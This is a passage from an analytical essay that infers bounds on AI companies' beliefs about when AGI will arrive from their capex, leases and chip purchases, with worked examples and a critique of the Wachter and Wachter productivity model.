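Amodei's defence of Anthropic's spending follows this logic. He said the company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, Anthropic would have to commit to capacity for 2027 well before it knew whether revenue would keep growing that fast. If it bought $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save it from bankruptcy.

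The $200 billion gap in Amodei's example is twenty times the annual revenue with which Anthropic began 2026. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027 and leave a gap of $750 billion. Leaving aside cash reserves and other costs, a company determined to survive if revenue grew only fivefold a year could commit to spending only about $250 billion a year. That limit would be the same whether the company thought tenfold growth had a 20 percent chance or an 80 percent chance. This is close to Amodei's conclusion that Anthropic should plan to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue, not trillions.

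Amodei was fairly confident about the arrival of powerful AI, but thought the trillions in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five. He gave the example of medicine, where a cure discovered by AI would still have to go through trials, approval and manufacturing. So even a risk-neutral buyer who gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving will decline the next unit if they think AGI, once it arrives, has less than a 27.7 percent chance of paying off in time.

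Patel argued that a real country of geniuses would justify spending $5 trillion on computing, because the geniuses could start their own companies if existing ones were slow to hire them. That weakens the argument from slow adoption, but not the one from bankruptcy. Amodei pointed out that if Anthropic bought enough computing for the geniuses to arrive in mid-2027 and they came in mid-2028, the company would fail before it could benefit from them.

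Patel also said that Amodei's position was compatible with a belief that trillions in revenue were ten years away, which Amodei denied. Amodei's restraint in spending is compatible with both his stated forecast and a much more sceptical one, so it doesn't show that he disbelieves what he says. His stating the forecast isn't strong evidence that he believes it either, because he raises money from investors who find it attractive.

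The danger of bankruptcy explains much less of the restraint in spending at the largest companies. A 40 percent loss on the roughly $200 billion Alphabet expects to spend in 2026 would be $80 billion, less than a third of its cash and securities. Alphabet could therefore spend considerably more without risking its survival. This protection would shrink if spending kept growing. Gerut gives expected capex of $300 billion for 2027, and a 40 percent loss on both years' spending would be $200 billion, about three-quarters of those holdings.

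Combining companies' spending can also be misleading. Amodei estimated that the AI industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that additions would roughly triple each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the capacity added in 2029 would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He considers this consistent with his forecast for AI, though no single company has to risk the whole amount. Anthropic's caution reflects its own risk of bankruptcy, so an observer could be misled by judging the industry by Anthropic's spending, or Anthropic by the industry's total.

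### Waiting to find out

A firm that can delay an investment compares buying now with the best it could do by waiting. It may therefore decline a unit today that is worth more than it costs, because it can buy one next year, when it will know more.

Take the last unit in the running example, which costs 100 and earns 60 without AGI or 400 with it. Suppose that waiting a year reveals whether AGI is coming, and that a firm that waits can still collect 80 percent of the AGI payoff. If the firm buys now, its expected profit is

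*p* × 300 − (1 − *p*) × 40 = 340*p* − 40.

If it waits and learns that AGI is coming, it pays 100 for a unit that earns 320 and makes a profit of 220. Discounted at 15 percent for the year's delay, this is worth 191 today. If it learns that AGI isn't coming, it buys nothing and loses nothing. The expected profit from waiting is therefore 191*p*, and the firm should buy now only if

340*p* − 40 ≥ 191*p*,

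which requires a probability of at least 26.9 percent. A firm at 20 percent would expect a profit of 28 from buying now, but 38 from waiting, so it would leave a profitable unit unbought.

How far the threshold rises depends on how much of the payoff survives the delay:

| Share of AGI payoff kept after a year | Value today of having waited, if AGI comes | Probability needed to buy now |
|---|---|---|
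| 25% | 0 | 11.8% |
| 50% | 87 | 15.8% |
| 80% | 191 | 26.9% |
| 100% | 261 | 50.5% |

An outsider usually doesn't know whether a firm thought it could wait. Suppose the next unit has the same payoffs as the last. If the firm couldn't wait, buying implies a belief in AGI of at least 11.8 percent, and declining implies a belief of at most 11.8 percent. If it could wait and keep 80 percent of the payoff, both thresholds rise to 26.9 percent. The bounds that hold in either case are therefore 11.8 percent for the lower bound and 26.9 percent for the upper bound. With the next unit's actual payoffs of 55 and 380, the upper bound is 30.5 percent, compared with 13.8 percent when the firm can't wait.

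A year of news is unlikely to settle whether AGI will arrive within a chip's lifetime. Less informative news makes waiting less valuable, so the threshold would be somewhere between 11.8 and 26.9 percent. Falling hardware prices make waiting more valuable. If the same capacity will cost only 70 next year, and the year's news again settles the question, the threshold rises to 32.6 percent.

Long construction times make it harder to keep 80 percent of the payoff. A company that orders a data centre only after AGI is in sight may have to wait another year or two for it to open, and by then rivals may have taken its customers or built enough capacity to bring down rents. Companies can partly avoid this by securing land, power and buildings now and postponing the servers, which are the larger part of Alphabet's planned spending. An observer who looked only at server spending might conclude that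 such a firm was sceptical about AGI when it was preparing to expand quickly.

If the hurdle rate used to calculate the payoffs already includes the premium for waiting that Jagannathan and colleagues describe, the analyst should not raise the threshold again.

### Detecting a binding constraint

Leaving a profitable unit unbought is one sign that a firm is constrained. Pichai's remark about lost cloud revenue suggests that Alphabet could have rented out more capacity to existing customers even without AGI. Suppose the next unit cost 100 and would have earned 110 without AGI and 380 with it. The upper-bound formula then gives minus 3.7 percent, which is impossible for a probability. Even a firm that was sure AGI wouldn't arrive should have bought the unit, so either something prevented the purchase or the estimate of 110 is wrong.

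If we take Pichai at his word, we may be unable to infer anything about Alphabet's belief in AGI from its spending in early 2026. The shortage removes the upper bound. The unmet demand suggests that the last unit Alphabet bought could have paid for itself without AGI, which removes the lower bound.

Delivery times offer a way around this problem. A firm that can't get more machines at the normal price may still be able to pay extra to get them sooner, and that is a choice it can refuse. Call the premium *x*. Let *e0* be the extra profit from having the unit a year earlier if AGI doesn't arrive, and *e1* the extra profit if it does. A firm that pays the premium must think that

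*p* ≥ (*x* − *e0*) / (*e1* − *e0*),

and one that declines must think that *p* is no higher than this. Suppose earlier delivery adds 10 to profit without AGI and 110 with it. Paying a premium of 20 implies a probability of at least 10 percent, while turning down the same offer at 30 implies at most 20 percent. This upper bound is valid during a shortage as long as the earlier delivery was really on offer. The comparison has to be with a firm order for next year. If the firm could cancel that order on learning that AGI wasn't coming, the analyst must also count the loss it would avoid by doing so.

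To relieve its capacity shortage, Alphabet is renting from other cloud companies at a higher cost than its own. Ashkenazi calls this a "bridging strategy" while Alphabet builds more capacity, and S&P Global reports that Alphabet expected it to put modest pressure on margins. An outsider can't calculate a bound without knowing how large this premium is, and even a large premium would imply little about Alphabet's beliefs if it could pass the premium on to customers who need the capacity now. An upper bound would require evidence that Alphabet turned down further capacity at a known price.

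Alphabet sells some of its AI chips, tensor processing units, although it says it is short of computing capacity. Suppose it sells a chip for 130 that would have earned 55 without AGI or 380 with it in Alphabet's own data centres. If Alphabet put the probability of AGI above 23.1 percent, keeping the chip would have been worth more than 130, so the sale suggests a lower probability. However, many of these chips go into customers' data centres. If Alphabet had no power or space for them, keeping them would have earned it much less, and the sale would give no upper bound. Pichai says the sales also give the company economies of scale, which is another reason to sell even if it thinks AGI is likely.

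How a company divides its existing machines can also tell us about its beliefs, because even a company that can't expand must choose who uses them. Pichai says that Alphabet first considers what its researchers need to train frontier models, then plans for search, YouTube and cloud customers. Suppose a machine earns 90 if the company rents it to a customer. If the company uses it for research, it earns 20 without AGI and 500 with AGI. Choosing the customer then implies that the company puts the probability of AGI at 14.6 percent or less.

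But an AI developer may also serve customers to finance later research. Amodei argues that a company without revenue couldn't raise money or buy more computing the next year, and that extra research spending brings diminishing returns. In his simplified example, raising research from 50 to 70 percent of a company's computing makes its model only about 1.4 times larger. The 90 from a customer therefore leaves out the value of being able to raise money, and the 500 from research may be too high for a company that already does a lot of it. Either error makes the upper bound of 14.6 percent too low.

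Households' spending choices alone may reveal little about the constraints they face. *Identifying Preferences When Markets Are Incomplete* (Tryphonides, 2021) studies how national consumption data can bound people's patience and risk aversion. A household that can borrow freely will shift spending between this year and next until it gains nothing by shifting more. One that can't borrow may have to spend less now than it would like. Without knowing which households are constrained, a researcher can conclude only that an extra dollar is worth at least as much now as later, after allowing for interest and impatience. This inequality would hold whether 1 percent or 99 percent of households were constrained.

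Tryphonides narrows the bounds by adding survey evidence on the share of Spanish households that had been refused a loan. This evidence helps only if the share changes over time, and it can't reduce the bounds to a single value while any households remain constrained. Even in a simulated economy where on average only 0.01 percent of households were constrained, knowing how their share varied narrowed the bounds considerably.

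The unknown in that research is households' preferences rather than companies' beliefs, but the same kind of evidence would help with capex. Useful quarterly records would include chip orders that suppliers cut, grid connections that utilities refused and loans that banks declined. Cases in which a shortage eased would be the most informative. If a supplier offered a company more chips at the same price, and the company had power, money and space for them and no reason to wait, its refusal would give a valid upper bound.

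## Bounding the arrival date

The bounds so far are on the probability that AGI arrives while a unit of capacity is in use. Forecasters more often give a date, such as the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of existing. Spending is weaker evidence about a date, because equipment earns nothing after it wears out. If a firm buys chips that last five years, its view of the sixth year doesn't affect the purchase.

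### From a purchase to a restriction on dates

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a firm gives to AGI arriving by the end of year *t*. It can rise from one year to the next but can't fall. As before, a unit of capacity costs *C* and earns *v0* without AGI, and it lasts *T* years. From the year AGI arrives until the unit wears out, it also earns an extra profit of *g* a year, counted at the end of each year. The firm therefore expects an extra *g* × *F*(*t*) at the end of year *t*. If it requires a return of *r*, it will buy the unit only if

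*v0* + *g* × [*F*(1)/(1 + *r*) + *F*(2)/(1 + *r*)² + … + *F*(*T*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*] ≥ *C*

Moving *v0* to the right and dividing by *g* gives

*F*(1)/(1 + *r*) + *F*(2)/(1 + *r*)² + … + *F*(*T*)/(1 + *r*)^*T* ≥ (*C* − *v0*)/*g*

In the running example, the last unit's shortfall, *C* − *v0*, is 40. Suppose the unit lasts five years, the firm requires a 15 percent return and *g* is 100. (If AGI arrived in the first year, the unit would earn 395 in total, close to the 400 used earlier.) The condition becomes

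0.870 *F*(1) + 0.756 *F*(2) + 0.658 *F*(3) + 0.572 *F*(4) + 0.497 *F*(5) ≥ 0.4

This is one inequality with five unknowns. Early arrival counts for much more than late arrival, because AGI in year one raises all five terms, while AGI in year five raises only the last. The weights add up to 3.352, about 6.7 times the last weight, so a one percent chance of AGI in year one does as much to justify the purchase as a 6.7 percent chance in year five.

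A buyer's probability that AGI arrives within five years is lowest when all of it falls on the first year. Even then, it must be at least 0.4/3.352, or 11.9 percent. The lower bound on the probability of arrival within four years is zero, because a firm could be certain that AGI won't come in that time and still buy the unit if it gives AGI at least an 80.5 percent chance of arriving in the fifth year.

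### Bounds for each year

The next unit has a shortfall of 45 and would earn an extra 95 a year after AGI. If the firm was free to buy it and had no reason to wait, declining it implies that the same weighted sum is at most 45/95, or 0.474. This gives an upper bound for every year:

| Year | Lower bound on the probability of AGI by the end of that year | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14.1% |
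| 2 | 0 | 19.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 27.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 44.3% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 95.3% |

A firm reaches the upper bound for a given year if it assigns that year the whole probability that AGI arrives before the unit wears out. At the upper bound for year three, for example, the firm gives AGI a 27.4 percent chance of arriving in year three and no chance in years one, two, four and five.

Even if every payoff is known exactly, the five-year probability can therefore be anywhere from 12 to 95 percent. One firm might give AGI a 12 percent chance of arriving this year and think it will otherwise never come. Another might be sure that AGI won't come for four years but give it a 90 percent chance in the fifth. Both would buy the last unit and decline the next, so an observer couldn't use these decisions to tell them apart.

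A single firm's beliefs can't reach the bounds for every year at once. A firm at the 11.9 percent lower bound for year five must put all of that probability in year one, while a firm at the 95.3 percent upper bound must put none of it there. A curve drawn through the lower bounds, or through the upper bounds, is therefore not a forecast that any firm could hold.

The figures also assume that extra profit begins in the year AGI arrives. If it begins a year later, AGI in year five comes too late to help, and the purchase implies at least a 16.1 percent chance of AGI within four years. With a two-year lag, it implies at least 23.2 percent within three years. Amodei thinks revenue may trail powerful AI by a year or two. If the buyer agrees, a chip purchase is stronger evidence that the buyer believes in early AGI. Without evidence that the buyer agrees, the valid lower bound is still 11.9 percent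 within five years.

### When the median date has a limit

The median date is the first year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50 percent. In the example, the earliest it could fall is year five, because the upper bound for year four is 44.3 percent. If a shortage prevented the firm from buying the next unit, the upper bounds no longer apply and the median could fall in year one.

Spending puts a latest date on the median only if the lower bound on *F*(*t*) at the end of the asset's life is more than one half. A firm that gives AGI a 12 percent chance within five years may think the chance stays at 12 percent forever, in which case it has no median date. The purchase is consistent with this belief because it restricts *F*(*t*) only while the unit is in use.

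For a single purchase by a risk-neutral firm, that requires the possible loss to be greater than the largest possible gain. Buying the five-year unit would imply a better than even chance of AGI within five years only if the unit earned less than about 24 a year in extra profit, instead of 100. The owner would then be risking 40 to gain less than 40. A large gain justifies the purchase even at a low probability of AGI, so people who expect AGI to be enormously profitable can't easily claim that chip purchases also show a median arrival date within the life of the chips.

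### What an assumed pattern adds

An analyst can get a date by assuming how the chance of AGI changes over time. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly chance *h* of AGI arriving, given that it hasn't arrived already. Then

*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

Putting this into the buying condition leaves *h* as the only unknown, and it must be at least 4.6 percent. At that rate, the probability of AGI passes 50 percent after 14.6 years, so the median arrival date is at most that far away. The declined unit limits *h* to at most 5.6 percent, so the median is at least about 12 years away. With both bounds, the five-year probability is between 21.1 and 24.8 percent, compared with 12 to 95 percent before.

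The firm bought and declined the same units as before, so the whole of this extra precision comes from the assumption. Other patterns give very different dates. In the table, each firm has just enough confidence in AGI to buy the last unit:

| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance in year one | Probability within five years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each year | 8.0% | 14.7% | None; total probability is 15.1% |
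| Stays constant | 4.6% | 21.1% | Year 15 |
| Doubles in year two, triples in year three, and so on | 2.1% | 28.3% | Year 8 |

The falling pattern might suit someone who thinks current methods will either reach AGI soon or stall, and the rising one might suit someone who expects each generation of models to help build the next. A constant chance simplifies the calculation, but a firm's accounts give no reason to prefer it to the other two. Anyone who derives a median date from capex should state which pattern they assumed and how the date changes under another.

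### Many assets and many years

With several assets, finding the extreme distributions by hand becomes tedious, but a linear program can find them. A linear program minimises or maximises one weighted sum of unknowns while keeping other weighted sums within stated limits. Here the unknowns are the probabilities that AGI arrives in each year, plus the probability that it arrives after those years or never. They can't be negative and must add up to one. Each unit the firm bought sets a minimum for one weighted sum, and each unit it freely declined sets a maximum for another. Minimising the sum of the first five unknowns gives the lower bound on the five-year probability, and maximising it gives the upper bound.

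Researchers who study cause and effect use the same method. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025) covers problems with more unknowns than constraints, where the data can limit the unknowns but not determine them. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) suggests linear programming when additional assumptions make a formula cumbersome to derive. According to *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026), the optimum of such a program is the sharp bound. Every value between the minimum and the maximum is possible, since any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted.

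With few constraints, these programs tend to return odd beliefs, such as a 12 percent chance of AGI this year and none afterwards. An analyst who finds these absurd can exclude them by adding a constraint. Suppose that, for the next twelve years, the firm thinks AGI is at least as likely to arrive in each year as in the year before. This constraint is linear because it only compares one unknown with the next. It narrows the bounds on the five-year probability from between 11.9 and 95.3 percent to between 21.9 and 34.7 percent, and puts the median arrival date no later than year twelve. It is less specific than assuming a constant yearly chance, but it excludes the belief that AGI will come soon or not at all.

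Adding a longer-lived asset can narrow the range without any assumption about the pattern. Suppose the firm also buys a building that costs 100 and lasts 25 years. The building has a shortfall of 40 and earns an extra 20 a year after AGI, once the cost of equipping it is deducted. The firm declines another building with a shortfall of 45 and extra profit of 19 a year. With the same 15 percent return, the bounds are:

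| Probability of AGI | From the chips | From the buildings | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 years | 0–44.3% | 0–56.6% | 3.0–44.3% |
| Within 5 years | 11.9–95.3% | 0–65.6% | 11.9–63.3% |
| Within 25 years | 11.9–100% | 30.9–100% | 49.0–100% |

The declined building lowers the five-year upper bound because AGI that arrives in year five would still raise a building's returns for another twenty years. A firm that was 95 percent sure of AGI by then would have wanted the building that this firm declined. Combining the two assets gives a much higher 25-year lower bound than either gives separately. By declining more chips, the firm showed that it didn't expect much from AGI in the first five years, so most of its reason for buying the building it did buy must come from the years after that.

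The combined bounds are also tighter than those from taking the best figure from each column. Allowing for both decisions at once gives an upper bound of 63.3 percent on the five-year probability, compared with 65.6 percent from the columns taken separately. A firm that put the probability at 65.6 percent would have to rule out AGI in the first four years, which would leave it too little reason to buy the chips.

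Sometimes no distribution satisfies all the constraints. If the building the firm bought would earn only 10 a year in extra profit, even certainty of AGI from year six onwards couldn't explain why the firm bought it and declined the chips. *The Identification Power of Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2025) addresses a similar conflict between constraints estimated from a limited sample by relaxing them as little as possible. In the example, reducing the building's shortfall from 40 to just under 36 would be enough. The calculation can't show that the shortfall was the mistaken figure, since the analyst could also have been wrong about the chips.

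The program allows extra profits to differ from year to year, as they would if AGI were most profitable while machines were scarce, but their values must be set before it is solved. Otherwise, the constraint would multiply one unknown by another. The analyst therefore has to choose values for the profits, solve the program, and repeat this across the defensible range.

### Chips and the contracts that cover them

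Chip purchases are most informative about whether AGI will arrive within the chips' useful life. If the last unit in the example wore out after three years instead of five, with the shortfall still at 40, buying it would imply at least a 17.5 percent chance of AGI within three years. If it wore out after two, buying it would imply at least a 24.6 percent chance within two years. In practice, a shorter life would also reduce ordinary earnings and so raise the shortfall. Whether chips last five years, the usual estimate, or two to three, as Burry estimates, therefore affects both the lower bound and the date to which it applies.

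Customer contracts can cover part of a chip's life. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that Microsoft has bought short-lived assets to match the length of its contracts. In its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said the value-weighted average duration of its backlog was 2.3 years. In its filing for the June quarter, Alphabet (2026) said it expected to earn just over half of its backlog within 24 months.

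A fixed-price contract protects the owner if AGI doesn't arrive, but gives the customer the benefit if it arrives early. Suppose a two-year contract halves the unit's shortfall to 20 and prevents the owner from earning extra profit until year three. Only the last three terms of the weighted sum remain, and the five-year lower bound is 11.6 percent, almost the same as without the contract. However, the owner now gains exactly as much from AGI in year three as from AGI in year one, so the purchase is less informative about the earliest arrival dates.

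### Buildings, power and land

Buildings last far longer. In July 2026, Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, citing its operating history and the use it expects to make of them. But if a firm discounts heavily, even a building with a 25-year life provides little evidence about AGI in the 2040s. At a 15 percent return, the first five years of the building's life carry 52 percent of the total weight, and the last ten carry less than a tenth. Even at an 8 percent return, the first five years carry 37 percent.

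Buildings are also easier to postpone than their long lives suggest. Amy Hood told analysts on the same call that investment in land and data-centre construction is "actually quite flexible", because Microsoft can change the timing of building work or stagger the installation of chips. If the firm in the example could learn early that AGI wasn't coming and stop building after losing 10 instead of 40, the 25-year lower bound from the building alone would drop from 30.9 to 10.1 percent. Chips have short lead times, so Microsoft can also choose the most expensive components late.

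Leases commit firms to more definite dates. The leases Alphabet had signed but not begun by the end of June 2026, mainly for data centres, start between 2026 and 2031 and have non-cancellable terms of one to 26 years. Signing a lease that starts in 2031 makes sense only if the firm expects the space to be useful after that date. AGI could arrive before 2031 and still make the lease profitable, so signing it is not evidence that the firm expects a late arrival.

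Suppose a firm refuses such a lease for five years of capacity starting in year six, with the same shortfall and extra profit as the declined unit when measured from the start of the lease. AGI arriving at any time before the end of year six would earn the full extra profit, so the firm must put the chance of AGI by then at no more than 14.1 percent. Refusing the unit that starts work now is consistent with a chance of up to 95.3 percent by the end of year five. However, a firm that refuses a 2031 lease in 2026 can usually sign another later, so it may have refused only because it prefers to wait.

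Companies can also limit their losses on some commitments. Alphabet's guarantees for other companies' data centres have remaining terms of up to 15 years. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space, and under some conditions it can pay to end the guarantee. Its maximum exposure is therefore larger than its expected loss if demand for AI disappointed, and using the maximum as the shortfall would make the lower bound too high.

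Power contracts work in a similar way, because electricity has other buyers. Suppose a firm commits to buy power for 15 years at 10 a year and could resell any power it didn't need for 8. After AGI, the same power would earn a profit of 20 a year. Each year the firm risks losing 2 to gain 20, so it must give AGI at least a 9.1 percent chance of arriving within 15 years. But the firm could still sign the contract if it were certain that AGI won't come for eleven years, as long as it were confident enough that AGI would come in the twelfth. Rijo reports that Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, but that total combines electricity with chips, servers and video rights. An analyst would need the length and resale terms of the power contracts separately.

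Land never wears out, so it has the longest horizon and usually the weakest implications. Suppose a plot costs 10, would be worth 8 in present value without AGI, and would earn an extra 4 a year indefinitely after AGI arrives. Buying it implies at least a 7.5 percent chance that AGI will arrive eventually, but nothing about whether it will arrive in the first 18 years. If the firm could resell the land for what it paid plus its required return, the purchase would imply nothing about AGI.

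### What the mix of spending reveals

If chips pay off early and buildings pay off over decades, a shift towards chips might suggest that a firm expects AGI sooner. Microsoft has made such a shift. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that about half of the company's $34.9 billion of capex in the September 2025 quarter went on processors. Short-lived assets then rose to two-thirds of capex, and to three-quarters by the September 2026 quarter. Over that year, quarterly spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion.

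The rising share of spending on chips could have more ordinary explanations. Microsoft opened 88 data centres in the year to June 2026, which supports the earlier suggestion that it was filling buildings it already had. Component prices had also risen, which increases the share spent on chips even if the firm buys the same number.

Accounting alone could explain the most recent change. Microsoft counts finance leases as capex but not operating leases, and assuming a longer building life means that more of its future leases will be classed as operating leases. CFO Dive reports that this cut the company's 2026 capex forecast from $190 billion to about $175 billion, though Microsoft said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. In the June quarter, finance leases made up $5.6 billion of the company's $41 billion of capex, mostly for large data-centre sites. If the new treatment had excluded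 all of them, the short-lived share of capex would have been 77 percent instead of two-thirds, even with the same chips and buildings.

Converge Digest reports that Alphabet's capex in the third quarter of 2025 had the same 60/40 split between servers and other infrastructure as its plans for 2026. Alphabet puts networking equipment in the same category as buildings, although the equipment wears out much sooner, so its split isn't comparable with Microsoft's. The difference between the two companies therefore isn't enough to conclude that Microsoft has brought forward its expected date for AGI while Alphabet has not.

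Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* deals with part of this problem. Companies define capex differently on earnings calls, so it makes their totals more comparable by adding cash spending to new finance leases, using standardised entries in their filings. These totals would still leave out a building that had moved from a finance lease to an operating lease. An analyst interested in dates therefore needs to add the operating leases back and sort all the commitments by when they start and end.

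With those records, the mix could be informative even for a firm that can't increase its total budget. Suppose the firm has 100 left and must choose between the chips and the building from the example, which have the same shortfall of 40. If it chooses the chips, it expects more extra profit from five years at 100 a year than from 25 years at 20 a year. If the firm is also certain that AGI will arrive by the end of year six, this choice implies at least a 23.2 percent chance of arrival within five years. The comparison works only if the firm already has powered space for the chips, because otherwise it has to build that first. It also fails for a firm with many empty buildings, which will buy chips whether it expects AGI in two years or in twenty.

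## Treating a published estimate as one point in a range

The closest published attempt to work out what firms must believe to spend this much on AI is a working paper by Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72. They conclude that the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has risen to about 2.7 times its old level. This figure assumes that all of the increase happened before 2024. If the firms were spending partly because they hoped for a future increase, the same model gives a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

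### How the model works

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's yearly output is

*Y* = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

where *K* is its capital stock and *z* is its productivity. Doubling the capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, so each further unit earns less than the one before. Firms add units until the last one earns exactly its user cost, which is the required return plus depreciation. Wachter and Wachter set these at 15 and 25 percent a year, so a unit that costs 100 has to bring in 40 a year.

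Productivity can also jump. With probability *p*, it will be *M* times as high next year, and firms have to choose their capital before they find out. They therefore add capital until

(1/3) × (*z*/*K*)^(2/3) × [1 − *p* + *p* × *M*^(2/3)] = 0.40

The part before the square brackets is what the last unit earns if productivity stays the same. The bracket, which Wachter and Wachter call Ω, scales this up to allow for the chance of a jump. It equals 1 if a jump is impossible. Solving for the capital stock gives

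*K* = *z* × (Ω/1.2)^(3/2)

Firms want more capital if productivity has already risen, or if they see a better chance that it will rise next year. An observer who sees only the capital can't tell which of these happened. Wachter and Wachter get a single number by assuming roughly zero chance of a further jump in productivity before 2028.

### Where the 2.7 comes from

The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the stock wears out each year, the stock was worth $620 billion. They then suppose that productivity rose by a factor of *M* before 2024 and that the firms expanded to their new target at once. Spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 would be

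620 × [0.25 + (*M* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *M*]

The terms in the bracket are one year of replacing the old capital stock, the expansion itself, and three years of replacing the larger stock. Wachter and Wachter put actual and expected spending at $2,452 billion, which gives an *M* of 2.69 and a target capital stock of about $1,667 billion. The required return cancels out if it was the same before and after the jump.

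About three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was a forecast for 2026 and 2027. No firm had issued guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending at $1,090 billion from contracts, leases and recent growth. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion they expected for 2026, the multiple would be 2.38.

The model also fits the timing of spending badly. Its firms spend about $1,200 billion in 2024 and $417 billion in each later year, but actual spending started at $226 billion and rose every year. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the multiple would be 3.4 to 5.0 if the firms caught up late in the period instead of at the start, because less of the new equipment would have worn out by the end. In their paper, the multiple falls to 2.22 if AI capital loses 15 percent of its value a year instead of 25 percent. Their preferred estimate is 2.69,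 but their variants range from 2.2 to 5.0.

All these figures also assume that the last unit earns no more than its required return. If the firms have market power and hold back capacity to keep prices high, productivity must have risen by more than the spending suggests.

### Why the growth forecasts need more than capex

The paper is best known for its growth scenarios, which depend on how many further jumps occur. Wachter and Wachter set the yearly chance of another 2.7-fold jump at 50 percent in 2028 and again in 2029, with any jump arriving the year after. Two coin flips give three scenarios:

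| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed chance | AI share of output | GDP added by AI by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $441bn |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $1,186bn |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $3,192bn |

The AI sector starts at about 3 percent of output. All of the added growth comes from its expansion, since the model leaves out any benefit to other industries. Even the moderate scenario would be a shock for the builders, because their investment would settle at less than half its 2027 level.

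The 50 percent is an assumption that doesn't depend on capex. Firms in the model don't foresee the coin flips before 2028, so the chance could be 5 or 95 percent without changing the 2.69. Wachter and Wachter defend their choice by noting that AGI forecasts vary widely. In the Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter says that nobody knows what will happen and that a coin flip is the best way to model this.

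Someone who has no idea what the probability is can't rule out 10 percent or 90 percent. Treating it as a coin flip hides this, even though a probability of one half makes the outcome as uncertain as possible. The call's host, Teddy Downey, suggested 30 percent, which would change the chances of the three scenarios to 49, 42 and 9 percent. Readers can enter another figure in Wachter and Wachter's spreadsheet, the *AI transition calculator*.

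For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use a yearly chance of 4 percent, which they take from the stock market. In May 2026, the dividends of the S&P 500 companies were about 1 percent of their share prices. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute this growth to repeated jumps in the AI sector, so that

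*p* × (2.69 − 1) = 0.07

which gives a *p* of about 4 percent. This step treats the dividends of the whole market as if they grew at the pace of the AI sector. If 2 of the 7 percentage points came from ordinary growth, *p* would be 3 percent. It also assumes that future jumps will be the same size as the first. If they were tenfold, share prices would imply a yearly chance of only 0.8 percent.

These assumptions matter more the further ahead the forecast goes. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30 percent to GDP by 2050, but in 44 percent of the simulated futures no further jump happens after 2030. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, recommends the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as extreme cases. That seems right, because the moderate scenario is the only one for 2030 that doesn't depend on luck.

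### Bubbles, races and the five firms

Wachter and Wachter estimate what managers believe, and they note that managers may be wrong. They give the example of the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when firms built far more capacity than customers then wanted. Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, models an AI investment surge based on temporary optimism. In his model, the technology can be real and the capital can remain useful even though share prices were too high.

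One slide calls the implied jump a lower bound and another calls it an upper bound, but the labels refer to different quantities. The jump is a lower bound on what managers believe, because managers who expected to earn more than the required return would have to believe in a larger jump. It is an upper bound on the true gain, because managers may be too optimistic. The lower bound fails if managers were spending in anticipation of a future jump, as the slides acknowledge elsewhere.

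Spending that rests on no forecast would be a more serious problem. On the Capitol Forum call, Jessica Wachter agreed with a listener's suggestion that the paper simply assumes the investments are rational. She thinks the assumption is reasonable because the largest companies have mostly allocated capital well over the past 20 years. Another listener asked whether the firms might expect the government to rescue them. The model leaves this out, but a firm that expected a rescue would have less to lose and would need less confidence in AI to invest.

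A race creates a different difficulty. If the winner takes most of the market, each firm may build as if it will be the winner, and their combined capacity will be more than any single forecast of demand could justify. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each firm, as if it expected to be the only survivor:

| Firm | Capex in 2022 | Capex, 2024–2027 | Productivity multiple |
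|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64bn | $700bn | 2.0 |
| Meta | $31bn | $441bn | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | $31bn | $579bn | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $24bn | $534bn | 3.6 |
| Oracle | $5bn | $198bn | 6.1 |

The multiples stay high, so a race can't easily explain the whole result. But they don't show that Oracle is three times as optimistic as Amazon, because they measure growth from each firm's 2022 spending. Amazon's 2022 spending included warehouses and delivery equipment. If half of that spending had nothing to do with AI and stayed constant, excluding it would raise Amazon's multiple from 2.0 to 3.0. Oracle had hardly started building in 2022, so almost any serious entry into the business would have produced a large multiple.

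### If the jump is still to come

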